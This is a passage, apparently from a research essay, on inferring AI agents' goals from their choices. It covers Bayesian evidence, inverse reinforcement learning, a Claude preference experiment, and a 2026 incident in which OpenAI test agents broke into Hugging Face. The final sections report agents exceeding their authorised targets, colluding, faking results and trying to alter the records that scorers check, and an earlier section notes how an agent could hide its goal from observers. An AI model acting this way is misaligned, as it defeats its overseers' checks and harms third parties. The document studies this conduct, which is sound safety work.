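In practice, the extent of this ambiguity depends on what the observer wants to know. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine value systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "Lawful Good" to "Chaotic Evil". The dungeon contained objects to take or leave and moral dilemmas in which the agent could join in, interfere or walk away. Starace and Soule then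 used other neural networks, trained on labelled games, to identify the character from its behaviour.

They identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network identified the value system only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

The difference comes mainly from how many goals lead to the same action. A heavy golden idol helps distinguish motivations, because a character who wants wealth should take it and one who wants speed should leave it. Helping a stranger reveals little about a character's value system, since a kind character would do it out of compassion, a law-abiding one because the rules require it, and a neutral one to keep things in balance. Betrayal has fewer innocent explanations, and the network recognised Chaotic Evil characters most often, at 59.4%, and Lawful Neutral characters least often, at 23.2%.

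The agents could also ask questions about their surroundings. These questions often revealed an agent's motivation, as when it asked what a sceptre was worth or whether anything blocked the way north. Questions could also distinguish a character who wanted to exploit captives from one who wanted to free them, but an agent that asks how to help someone might have any of several values. When the researchers filled 81% of the dungeon with moral dilemmas instead of 30%, and also gave one type of network the agents' questions, its accuracy at identifying value systems rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

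Starace and Soule next had other language models play the same characters, and applied the original networks without retraining them.

| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified | Value system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

For the largest model, the network labelled 99% of the games Lawful Good. These figures measure how well a classifier transfers, so a network trained on each model's own games might do better. But an auditor who trained a classifier on one model and used it on another could get labels that are confident but wrong.

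Even the result for the original model may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers designed the objects to separate the four motivations and kept only games in which the agent mostly behaved as its character should. The labels are also open to doubt. In one game, an agent playing Chaotic Evil was offered power over helpless prisoners and reported the abuse to the authorities, yet the scoring system rated this as highly consistent with its character. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training makes it reluctant to play villains. Some of the 66% of errors may therefore come from the model playing its character badly rather than from a limit on what behaviour can reveal.

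It is also unclear whether the characters' goals were the model's own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* asks whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions. Similarly, one could say that all 36 of these agents had the same goal of playing the part in the prompt. The networks showed that behaviour can reveal an assigned role, but they did not show whether the same is true of a goal acquired in training.

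### Are there goals to find?

All these difficulties presuppose that the agent has a particular goal, even if the observer can't identify it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt this. They argue that an agent's goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measurement depends on the model the observer uses.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a definition under which an agent has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour. Under this definition, a mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze wants cheese. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants some, so random wandering fits the goal perfectly. The definition can exclude this case by requiring that the mouse be able to affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether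 the mouse can do so may depend on how the observer describes the situation.

A more serious problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that reaches the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the existing evidence may fit both versions. If a coding agent never runs out of time, we may be unable to tell whether its goal is to pass the tests or to pass them before the time limit.

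They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence that the parameters lacked this information. Running each network on examples of both tasks would presumably have revealed which one it had learned, so its parameters must have contained the information in a form that the classifier couldn't use.

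Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept the best answer to their scepticism, which is that an observer can treat a goal as a tool for predicting behaviour, state the assumptions behind it, and use it only where they hold. In Brown and Young's mazes, there may be no fact about whether a network really wanted crosses, but a single score per object usually predicted which object it would reach first. Shah and colleagues' result adds the condition that a planner must predict behaviour better with the goal than without it.

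On this view, the observer only has to describe a goal in as much detail as the decision requires. Someone who always gives a coding agent plenty of time doesn't need to know whether it wants to pass the tests or to pass them before the time limit. But if one of the tests is wrong, it matters a great deal whether the agent wants to pass the tests or to make the program work.

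## How much can a few choices establish?

Even when two goals would lead an agent to choose differently, an observer may see too few choices to tell the goals apart. Observing more choices reduces this uncertainty, but it can't distinguish goals that produce identical behaviour. The number of choices needed depends on how probable each goal was at the start and how differently the goals make an agent behave.

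### Adding up the evidence

When the coding agent opened the grading script first, the probability that it wanted to pass the grader by any means rose from 5% to 20%. Suppose the company gives it two more programs to repair, and each time it opens grading material first. If the choices are independent, the observer applies the same three likelihoods each time: 0.60 for passing the grader, 0.10 for fixing the bug and 0.25 for reading everything. The probability of the grader goal rises to 51% after the second choice and 77% after the third.

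These results depend heavily on the prior. The table keeps the prior for reading everything at 15% and assigns the remainder to fixing the bug.

| Prior for passing the grader | After one choice | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 5% | 20% | 51% | 77% |
| 20% | 54% | 82% | 94% |

After three choices, the observer in the first row thinks there is a 55% chance that the agent wants to read everything, while the observer in the last row is almost certain that it wants to pass the grader.

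With only two goals to compare, it is easier to work with odds. Each choice multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two goals, so it adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. Opening grading material is six times as likely for an agent that wants to pass the grader as for one that wants to fix the bug, which adds ln 6, or 1.79. Opening anything else is 2.25 times as likely for the bug fixer, which subtracts 0.81. An agent that wants to pass the grader opens grading material 60% of the time, so on average each choice adds

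0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 ≈ 0.75.

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two goals' choice probabilities. If g is the agent's true goal and h is a rival, the general formula is

D = Σ P(c | g) ln [P(c | g) / P(c | h)],

where the sum runs over the possible choices c. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if both goals make every choice equally likely, and then no number of choices will help.

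The observer started with odds of 1 to 16. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, a rise in log-odds of ln(16 × 19), or 5.72 nats. At 0.75 nats per choice, that takes about eight choices on average, but the number varies widely by chance. Four grading choices in a row would be enough, yet for about 40% of agents that do want to pass the grader, the odds would still be below 19 to 1 after eight choices.

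Eight choices are enough partly because these two goals lead to very different behaviour. If bug fixers opened grading material half the time, each choice would add only 0.02 nats of evidence, and the observer would need about 280 choices. The observer needs about 15 to rule out the goal of reading everything. That goal started out much less probable than fixing the bug, but a curious agent behaves more like one that wants to pass the grader than a bug fixer does.

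### When the choices aren't independent

Choices within a single run are rarely independent. Suppose the grading script refers to two helper files, and any agent that opens the script has an 80% chance of opening each helper, whatever its goal. The second and third choices then each multiply every goal's product by the same 0.8, so the probability of the grader goal stays at 20%. An observer who counted those choices as separate evidence would estimate it at 77%.

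Treating repeated runs by the same agent as independent can also overstate the evidence. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes a test in which researchers edited a model's estimate of a simulated walker's beliefs, so that the walker appeared to think its destination was closed. The predicted probability of that destination usually fell. When they counted each of 206 walks separately, the probability of a result this consistent arising by chance was less than one in a million. When they averaged the walks by agent, they had only 15 data points, and the probability was about 6%. For agents the model hadn't seen in training, it was 0.4%, so the effect is probably real, but the evidence is far weaker than the first figure suggests.

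An analyst can account for the dependence between successive situations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the agent's record as a chain in which each situation depends on the one before, and still bounds the error from a finite sample. But the analyst must then know or estimate how one choice leads to the next.

### When the likelihoods are wrong

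A wrong likelihood is worse than a small sample, because more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose bug fixers actually open grading material 40% of the time, perhaps to check the output format, but the observer still assumes 10%. Each choice by an honest agent then adds, on average,

0.4 × 1.79 − 0.6 × 0.81 ≈ 0.23

to the log-odds that it wants to pass the grader. After about 25 choices, the observer will typically be 95% sure that an honest agent is cheating, and further choices will only strengthen this belief. The break-even point is about 31%. If honest agents open grading material more often than that, they look guiltier the longer the observer watches.

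The observer settles on whichever candidate comes closest to the agent's real behaviour, and 40% is closer to 60% than to 10%, as measured by the divergence. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a similar result for inferred rewards. It bounds the divergence between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour that the inferred reward predicts by the sum of two terms. The first term shrinks as the observer collects more runs. The second reflects how badly the best reward in the analyst's chosen family fits the agent, and no amount of data reduces it.

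### How much data inverse reinforcement learning needs

IRL has to estimate many unknown rewards at once, so it generally needs more data than comparing two goals does. Theorists describe how much data it needs with upper and lower bounds. An upper bound is an amount that is always enough for some method, while a lower bound is an amount below which every method will fail on at least one problem.

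Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper bound that grows as n² log(nk), where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they proved a lower bound that grows as n log n. They constructed a large collection of problems that need different rewards but produce data with only a small divergence between any two problems, so each observation reveals little about which problem the observer is facing.

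Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data an observer needs to find the whole set of rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. When the environment works the same way at every step, the requirement grows roughly as

H²SA / ε² × (log(1/δ) + S).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a run, ε is the largest error the observer will accept in any reward, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the data needed, because the divergence between two nearly equal probabilities shrinks with the square of their difference. Greater confidence requires much less additional data, since δ appears only inside a logarithm.

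Their main result assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy. All this data is needed to learn how the environment works, including what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one of their hardest cases, the agent always takes the same action, and one of the other actions is slightly more likely to lead to a particular state. Until the observer learns which action that is, it can't tell what rewards would make the agent's choice the best one. Similarly, someone who wants to know why an agent opened one file needs some idea of what it would have found in the others.

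The bounds leave a wide gap in practice. Consider a problem with ten states, two actions, runs of twelve steps, and rewards between −1 and 1. For an error of at most 0.1 with 97% confidence, the formulas from Metelli and colleagues give a minimum of 2,100 observations in the hardest case, while the number they prove sufficient is in the hundreds of millions. The two formulas grow at the same rate apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

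An observer needs to see more choices when the agent makes mistakes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier bounds assumed a perfectly rational agent, whose optimal policy an observer can learn by seeing it act once in each state. If the agent is only noisily rational, one action isn't enough to establish what it usually does in that state.

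Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study agents of this kind and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Earlier work guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n. In the simplest case, where each action has a predictable result and the model is correct, the squared error is also proportional to the number of features, and no method can do much better. An analyst who can describe an agent's possible aims with five features instead of fifty therefore needs about a tenth as many runs, however many states there are. But the analyst will miss any aim that those five features can't describe. These results are purely theoretical, and their measure of error gives little weight to differences between rewards that hardly affect behaviour.

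Rare situations can also determine how many runs an observer needs. A proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance that at least one of the states the agent sometimes visits is missing from N independent runs:

chance ≤ (number of states) × (1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance that a run includes the rarest of them. With 20 states, the rarest of which appears in 5% of runs, 117 runs are enough to bring the chance of missing any state below 5%. If the rarest appears in 1% of runs, it takes 597. This matters if an agent's goal would show only when, say, the grading script happens to be writable.

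Successful imitation takes much less data. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on three simulated robots that learned movement from either ten recorded demonstrations or one. With one demonstration, they scored 91%, 84% and 75% of what they scored with ten. These scores measure imitation, though, not whether the method found the demonstrator's reward.

An observer can also learn from fewer demonstrations by choosing where to watch the agent. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first observe the agent in each available environment in turn, then choose the environments that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about its reward. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Their guarantee does not get worse as the number of available environments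 grows.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

All of these figures are averages or guarantees about error. An auditor may more practically want to know how far an agent can get before its goal becomes clear. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin a shortest route to more than one goal. The measure assumes that the agent takes a shortest route to its goal, that each action has only one possible result, and that the observer sees everything.

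Their example is an airport with gates for domestic and international flights. Suppose the hall is a five-by-five grid. A passenger enters at the middle of the bottom row, and the gates are in the top corners. The shortest route to either gate takes six steps, four up and two to the side, in any order. A step to the left rules out the right-hand gate, because a passenger heading there would have to undo it. A step up is consistent with either gate, so the passenger can take four steps up before having to turn, and the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

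A single barrier directly above the entrance reduces this to zero. The passenger has to turn left or right immediately, and the route to either gate is still six steps long. Keren and colleagues search for changes like this, which reveal the goal sooner without making any goal harder to reach. They calculate the worst-case distinctiveness by imagining two agents with different goals and giving them a small discount for every step they take together. The discount is too small to justify leaving a shortest route, so the lowest-cost joint plan keeps the agents together for as long as possible. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), a later version, measures the cost of these shared actions instead of counting them.

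The worst case can be far from typical. There are 15 shortest routes to each gate, and only one of them keeps the goal hidden for all four steps. A passenger who picked one of these routes at random would take an average of 1.3 steps before turning.

An agent willing to waste a few steps can hide its goal for longer than the worst-case distinctiveness allows. This is a serious limitation for software agents. If opening a file takes almost no effort, a coding agent can first open all the files an honest agent would open and then turn to the grading script.

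The airport example also shows why the most likely observation may be the least useful. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) imagine an observer who can monitor only one square. The agent will probably cross a square on the best route to both goals, but seeing it there reveals little about which goal it is pursuing. A square on the way to only one goal is much more informative, and the observer learns something even if the agent never appears there.

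### Recognising a goal early

In experiments, a person's gaze can reveal their goal before their actions do. In *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of 20 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes to connect cities named on their secret cards. At the start of a game, there are no moves from which an observer could infer the players' goals, but the players are already looking at the routes they might want.

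The program set a prior based on how long and how often a player looked at each route. It then used planning to judge how well the routes already claimed fitted each possible aim, and combined this with the prior using Bayes' rule. The researchers had the program predict which of 79 routes the player would claim, with and without the gaze data, and compared the predictions.

| Predictions considered | Correct with gaze | Correct without gaze |
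|---|---|---|
| Ten most likely routes | 71% | 47% |
| Five most likely routes | 63% | 35% |
| Most likely route | 55% | 23% |

Gaze improved accuracy in 16 of the 20 games, made no difference in three, and made the predictions worse in one. The players in that game were trying to block each other, an aim the researchers had left out of the planner. They may have been looking at routes they wanted to block, which the program would have treated as routes they wanted to take. One game is weak evidence, but we would expect this result when the true goal is missing from the planner's list.

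The players whose gaze was analysed didn't know that their opponents could see it. *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (2020), a follow-up with 40 players, also tested deceptive gaze. Under natural conditions, adding gaze improved accuracy by 22% and revealed players' intentions about 90 seconds earlier. When gaze was deceptive or only partly rational, combining moves and gaze was still 9% more accurate than using either alone.

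*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* shows how accuracy rises during a single journey. Its simulated pedestrians have lasting preferences, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. Each walk ends at one of 24 destinations, so guessing would be right about 4% of the time. A neural network is given the first part of a walk, along with earlier walks by the same pedestrian, and estimates what the pedestrian wants and believes. The table compares it with a simpler network that is given only the current walk.

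| Share of the walk seen | Current walk only | With estimated desires and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% |
| 70% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% |

Halfway through the walk, the better network was still wrong almost two thirds of the time. A Bayesian planner that was given the pedestrians' rule for choosing their steps did no better at that point. It was right 34.8% of the time, rising to 67.7% after it had seen 90% of the walk. The low early scores therefore seem to be mostly due to a lack of evidence rather than a weak network.

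Nearly all of the network's success in the first row could have come from information about the pedestrian's habits, which serve as a prior. Always guessing the place the pedestrian had visited most often in earlier walks, without using the current walk, was right 12.3% of the time. For unfamiliar pedestrians, the network did worse than this rule after 10% of the walk, at 11.7% against 15.4%, and overtook it only after 20%.

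Removing the estimated beliefs from the network changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the estimated desires lowered it substantially. The network was also poor at detecting which places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An observer who sees only a few choices may therefore learn what an agent usually wants well before learning what it believes.

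### Picking the suspicious run out of thousands

An auditor with many logs will tend to look for the strangest one. Suppose there are 10,000 runs, each by a different agent. Unknown to the auditor, 20 agents want to pass the grader by any means, 1,500 want to read everything, and 8,480 want to fix the bug. The auditor picks out every run in which the agent's first three choices were all grading material. Assume that these choices are independent, to give chance as small a role as possible.

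| Goal | Agents | Chance of three grading choices | Expected number picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the grader by any means | 20 | 21.6% | 4.3 |
| Read everything | 1,500 | 1.6% | 23.4 |
| Fix the bug | 8,480 | 0.1% | 8.5 |

About four of the 36 or so agents picked out, or 12%, want to pass the grader. Yet an auditor who applied the original prior of 5% to any one of their logs would conclude that the agent had a 77% chance of wanting this. Bayes' rule still works for a log selected from thousands, provided that the prior reflects how common the goal is among all the agents searched, which here makes it 0.2% rather than 5%.

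A correct prior doesn't help if the auditor decides what counts as suspicious after reading the logs. With enough files, agents and times of day to choose from, some pattern will look damning in at least one honest run. The auditor then calculates likelihoods for a pattern chosen because it had occurred. To avoid this, the auditor can define suspicious behaviour first and then apply the definition to choices the agent hasn't yet made.

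### Theories that the data could not contradict

A theory can also look successful because the agent made too few choices to contradict it. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by calculating how often someone choosing at random would fail the same test, which is the test's *power*. If random choosers nearly always pass, the agent's passing is only weak evidence for the theory.

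We can test whether an agent has a consistent ranking of files by offering it two files at a time. Choices from only one or two different pairs can never rule out a consistent ranking. With three files and all three pairs, there are eight possible patterns of choice, and only two are inconsistent (x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse). An agent choosing at random therefore fails the test only a quarter of the time.

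| Files | Pairs offered | Possible patterns | Consistent patterns | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% |

A pass is stronger evidence when the test has more power. An agent with a consistent ranking always passes. With three files, a random chooser passes 75% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of a ranking by only 1.3. With five files, it multiplies them by 8.5. In the payment-plan experiment at Waseda University, nearly all random choosers passed the test of the original model of limited attention, so a pass was weak evidence there too.

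However, random choice is a weak alternative to test against. An agent that wants to fix the bug and one that wants to pass the grader by any means could both rank files consistently. Both would then pass this test every time, so it could not distinguish them even with a thousand files.

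## What have AI agents' choices of what to read shown about their aims?

In two recent cases, researchers inferred language-model agents' aims from what the agents chose to read. The first was a controlled experiment in which a model typically read 10 to 17 letters per session. The second, an inquiry into a real break-in, drew on more than a thousand very long logs, but the investigators could not control what the agents knew.

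### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether three of Anthropic's Claude models would read about the subjects they had said they liked. The researchers first asked each model 300 times, using three wordings, what it would like to talk about. When asked what they would most like to talk about, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually named themes such as consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity.

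Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms off a hallway and 20 letters in each room. One room held letters on the model's favourite subjects, one held coding problems, one held repetitive tasks such as making lists, and one held criticism that belittled the model. The software assigned these themes to different rooms in each session and shuffled the letters, so that a habit of entering Room 1 would not be mistaken for an interest in a subject.

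Every session began with a tour in which the model saw the first 25 words of each letter, so it had seen part of every option before choosing what to read. It wrote a sentence or two about each room, and the software kept these notes in its input for the rest of the session. After the tour, the model could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway, or wait and think. The researchers told it only that it was an AI agent reading letters.

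Each model had ten sessions under each of three sets of rules. In the first, it explored freely. In the second, it received 200 coins after its fourth letter and learned that entering a room now cost 20 coins for its favourite subjects, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it learned at the same point that entering a room would earn it 2 coins for its favourite subjects, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. The table shows the average percentage of letters read that were on the model's favourite subjects. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25%.

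| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When they could explore freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the subjects they had named. Sonnet 3.7 did not, and in four of its ten free sessions it read exactly two letters from every room.

The first room a model entered is clearer evidence of its preferences, because it had not yet heard about any coins. Opus 4 started with its favourite subjects in 23 of 30 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16. Choosing at random would give seven or eight. So even Sonnet 3.7 seems to have had a mild preference that did not show in its later reading.

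The time a model spent in a room was a poor measure of its interest in the letters there. Opus 4 spent much of each 20-minute session writing about what it had already read. Sonnet 4 usually read for about ten minutes and then stayed in one room writing reflections. Sonnet 3.7 tended to stop after five or six minutes and report that it had finished, so the researchers shortened its sessions to ten minutes.

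### When the favourite letters cost more

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 kept reading their favourite letters, and Tagliabue and Dung take this as a sign of strong preference. They argue that ordinary consumers would have almost stopped buying something that cost ten times as much as the alternative.

But the cost was lower than it looks. The model paid only to enter a room, so 20 coins gave it access to all 20 letters. Opus 4 still had at least 128 of its 200 coins at the end of every session with a recorded balance. It ended one session with 198, so the only room it had paid to enter was the criticism room, and it read four favourite letters in that session without paying for them. The averages in the table also include the four letters that each model read before the prices applied, which made up between a quarter and a third of the total. The coins also had no use, and Tagliabue and Dung concede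 that the models might not have regarded spending them as a cost.

Opus 4's share fell only slightly under either set of prices, and with ten sessions of each kind this could easily be chance. Sonnet 4's fall from 55% to 28% is too large to be easily explained by chance, but it may reflect a mistake about the rules. Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could pay once and keep reading, and a reader who thinks every letter costs 20 coins will buy fewer of them even if she likes them a lot. An observer who assumed that Sonnet 4 understood the prices would conclude that its preference was weak.

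Rewards had a bigger effect on Sonnet 3.7. It collected an average of 1,150 coins per session, which takes at least 57 paid entries, but read fewer than six letters in the criticism room. An observer who saw only which rooms it visited would think it was very interested in criticism, but would mostly drop that view after seeing how few letters it read.

Sonnet 4 also collected coins this way in several sessions, reaching 1,162 in one of them. By then it had stopped reading the critical letters, yet it wrote that there was "something almost magnetic" about facing its critics. Sonnet 3.7 described its behaviour more accurately, as a shift from exploring content to accumulating coins efficiently. Opus 4 wrote in one session that it had to resist the temptation to collect coins, and it stayed in the hallway for most of the remaining time.

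### Preference, habit or prompt

A stable preference and a trained habit would explain equally well why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 kept starting with their favourite subjects wherever the software put them. If training made these models inclined to write about consciousness whenever the text allows it, that inclination could produce both the stated interest and the choice of room. Tagliabue and Dung treat agreement between a model's words and its behaviour as support for both measures, but this support is weaker if the words and behaviour have a common cause. The distinction between preference and habit may not matter to someone who only wants to predict which room the model will enter next.

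Tagliabue and Dung also consider whether the models were trying to please someone. They point out that the letters seemed to come from many users with different interests, so there was no single person to please. The models were therefore unlikely to be flattering the letter writers. But the software invited the model to write a diary entry every 30 seconds, and a model might choose what to read to impress whoever would read the diary.

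The prompt affected what the models did. In early tests, the researchers told Sonnet 3.7 how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, and it then finished each room before moving on. When they told it there were 80 letters in all, it treated the number as an instruction to read every one. They discarded both versions. The prompt also affected what the models said about themselves. In a separate experiment, Opus 4 filled in a questionnaire about its wellbeing, with possible scores from 42 to 294. Its average score rose from 178 to 204 when the researchers asked it to format its answers as computer code.

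The alternatives to the model's favourite subjects were coding problems, chores and insults. No room offered an engaging subject that the model had not named, so a model with no special interest in consciousness might still choose it over those three.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tend to pick such letters when nothing is at stake, but much weaker evidence of how strong that preference is. Tagliabue and Dung designed it to study welfare, assuming that a being is usually better off when its preferences are satisfied. They are uncertain whether they measured welfare, and they leave open whether these models can have any. They also accept that their results aren't strong evidence that the models have preferences under stricter definitions of the term.

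### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) first explained this as a search for answers, saying that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face's findings fit that explanation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company found that the only customer files the agents had accessed were challenge solutions in five datasets.

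Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research reached a different conclusion from the agents' logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, the program that would decide whether they had passed. The case for this rests on what the agents already had:

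1. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, and one agent confirmed the method against a real flag. They could now produce the correct flag for any task.
2. From a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag that they had not obtained through the specified flaw.
3. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were.
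4. Another copy of the flag would therefore gain them nothing, but knowing how the check worked might help them get past it.

This is another example of the value of information. Suppose passing a check is worth 100 to an agent. The agent already has the right flag but thinks it has only a 10% chance of passing, and that knowing how the check works would raise this to 40%. That knowledge is worth 30 to the agent, while a second copy of the flag is worth nothing.

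The agents were wrong about the check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using one, so any agent could have passed by submitting its flag. Information about the scorer would also have been useless to an agent that knew this. An observer can make sense of the attack as a search for that information only by taking the agents' false belief into account.

The argument has a gap, because an answer key could contain flags and also a worked solution that uses the intended flaw. Such a solution would satisfy even the strict scorer the agents imagined. The reasoning above rules out this motive only for agents that were sure no such solution existed, and not all of them were, though many were. The timing also leaves some doubt. OpenAI's technical report from August dates the first requests for test material on Hugging Face to 8 July, the day the agents made contact, so some may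 have started looking before they could produce flags.

The agents' other actions support the investigators' interpretation. Some agents left scripts that would report how the scorer ran after they had submitted their answers. The agent that did most to coordinate the early work devoted more than 15% of its assignments to ways of altering the record of an agent's actions. Both projects make sense for agents trying to get past a check, but neither would help an agent find an answer key.

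### What the agents wrote

Wijk and colleagues could also read the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
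| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows are too close to settle the question. The AI model also picked a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Even these motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt for the solution in it or for clues about how the scorer had judged it. One leading agent wrote that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which fits either purpose. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail.

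The agents' written reasoning also revealed a motive that would have been hard to infer from their actions alone. Agents set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers, even though a malfunction could make the agents fail. The reports could not help the agents that set them up, because their runs would already be over. By the value-of-information formula, an agent that cared only about its own score should have taken no risk to produce such a report. Some agents wrote that they were doing it to help their peers, and one called it altruistic.

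The agents may have had reasons other than concern for others. An OpenAI researcher noted that they had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases, so some may have just been following requests. Agents that had already seen their flag also gave up less than it appears, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

Written reasoning is good evidence of a motive only if the agent isn't writing it for an audience. There is some reason to trust it here. Many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, but the investigators found none trying to disguise its reasoning. Agents also wrote things that a careful liar would leave out, such as "the user only authorizes target server", just before going beyond that server. But Sonnet 4's remarks about its critics show that a model can write a flattering account of its actions without any sign of trying to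 deceive anyone. The account of the scorer is more credible than Sonnet 4's because the agents' other projects support it.

Public accounts of the motive differ partly because they describe it at different levels. In its August report, OpenAI still presents the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes it as an attempt to conceal a cheat. The agents wanted to pass, thought that passing required hiding how they had got the flag, and thought that hiding it required knowing how the scorer worked. Someone deciding how to protect answer keys needs to know that the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since locking up the answers would not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

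### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editorial judgements.

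OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident, so the investigators could not run new copies, tell them that there was no check, and see whether they lost interest in Hugging Face. The logs contain one similar case that arose without intervention. The coordinating agent had hoped that Hugging Face might also host the programs it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no sign of this. But its log ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

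The records were incomplete and partly false. About 7% of the logs contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out better ones. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although the other 5% of the agents were copies of that model. It made mistakes, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading, which could have made the agents' motives look more reasonable than they were.

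### What the agents already knew

In both cases, we can interpret what an agent looked for only by considering what it already knew and what else it could have chosen. Tagliabue and Dung controlled what the models knew by giving each one the same preview of all 80 letters during their tour. They could therefore treat the next choice as a preference among known options, although only among those four rooms.

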